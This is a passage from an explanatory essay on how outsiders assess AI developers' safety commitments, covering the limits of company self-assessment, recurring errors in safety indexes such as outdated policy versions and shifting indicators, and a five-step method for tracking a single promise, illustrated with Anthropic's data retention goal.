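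Self-assessment gets harder as the questions become more important. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. Outsiders could see from the report's publication that Anthropic had kept this promise, but they couldn't check in the same way whether the report's conclusion was right.

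A company that reports its own failures gives some evidence of honesty. Anthropic disclosed the late tests and three other shortfalls in its 2024 review, which is still one of the few public lists of a developer's breaches of its own policy. But Anthropic decided what counted as a breach and how much each one mattered. A yearly outside review now also covers what counts as a breach, but only of the policy's procedural requirements.

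### Errors that recur

Most of these methods measure text better than conduct, because text is what outsiders can get. A score based only on a company's policy stays the same whether the company does more than the policy requires or ignores it. The Index includes some conduct, such as how a company responds to incidents, but its evidence ends in early June. The Summer 2026 grades therefore don't reflect the July attack on Hugging Face or the companies' responses to it.

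Reviewers can also end up grading an outdated version of a policy. The Institute's reviewers graded version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although version 3.3 had taken effect on 26 May, eight days before the cutoff for evidence. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July, the day after Axios reported the results. The differences probably wouldn't have changed the grade, but a reader who checked the latest policy might not have found the wording that the reviewers judged.

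Comparisons over time are unreliable if the test changes. The Index covered six companies in 2024. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced an edition covering seven, and later editions covered eight and then nine. A company's rank can drop because a better one joined. The latest edition also added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the area on current harms, so part of any change in that grade comes from the new indicators. The safest comparison uses only companies and indicators that appear in both editions, but readers can't isolate the shared indicators because the Institute publishes grades only for whole areas.

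Outsiders can learn little about resources from any of these methods. The Institute asked companies about their safety teams. In its comparison of safety frameworks, several companies named teams or described their work, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+" technical staff. Those answers would not show whether the leading developers' safety staff had doubled or halved between editions.

Trackers also sometimes reward companies for making vague promises. Four companies in the Index have no framework of their own, so the reviewers had only general pledges to assess. One reviewer dismissed these as "generic", and they earned little credit. DeepSeek and Mistral still got an F. Because the grades measure quality, they also don't show whether a company broke a promise or never made one. Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and DeepSeek hadn't.

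Candour can lower a company's standing too. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Institute how its outside tests related to its own use of a model. It disclosed that some testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use", and the reviewers criticised it for this. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they gave the reviewers nothing specific to criticise. OpenAI still ranked first for risk assessment, so the disclosure did it little harm. A fairer rule would credit the disclosure, mark the practice separately, and score silence lower than an admission of the same fault.

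### How to follow one commitment

Someone who cares about a single promise can avoid many of these errors, because checking one promise requires no average, ranking or weights. The check takes five steps.

1. Save the exact wording, with its date and any conditions or definitions it depends on.
2. Write down what would count as a breach before looking for evidence. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust the standard to fit what turns up.
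3. Record each piece of evidence, who supplied it and whether anyone independent has confirmed it.
4. Code the text and the practice separately, with "unknown" as a possible answer for either.
5. Log the company's reason for any change, in its own words, and note whether it gave the reason before or after the change.

Anthropic's goal for a report on data retention is a useful test because it sounds simple. Data retention matters for safety because a company that keeps conversations longer can search more of them for signs of misuse, though its users lose some privacy.

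| Step | Entry for the data retention goal |
|---|---|
| Wording | A "comprehensive internal report" on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards. Save the original Roadmap of 24 February 2026, including any target date, and the update of 2 April |
| Breach | No finished report by the target date, or a report that ignores a major safeguard that relies on stored data. A decision to leave retention unchanged would not be a breach, because the goal didn't promise a change |
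| Evidence | Anthropic's statement of 2 April that it had completed the goal. The report is internal, and no independent confirmation is known |
| Text | Completed and retired, with no sign that Anthropic weakened the goal first |
| Practice | Reported as kept, unverified |
| Reason | Anthropic said it had achieved the goal |

Calling a claim "unverified" does not accuse the company of lying. Anthropic probably did write the report, since its own staff could easily expose a false claim and the company would gain little from making one. But outsiders can't judge whether the report was comprehensive, and most of the goal's value depends on that.

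The entry could change with better evidence, such as an embedded evaluator reading the report and confirming what it covers, or Anthropic summarising the report's findings in a Risk Report. If the company later changed how long it keeps data and cited the report, that would suggest the work had some effect. That change would belong in a new row, because the original goal ended when the report was finished.

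The research projects need a different entry. Anthropic met its goal of launching them and then replaced that goal with new ones. The old goal should stay in the record as completed, and each new goal should get its own row, with its own wording and test for a breach. If a reader overwrote the old row, a later failure of the projects would look like a failure to launch them, or the successful launch would hide the later failure.
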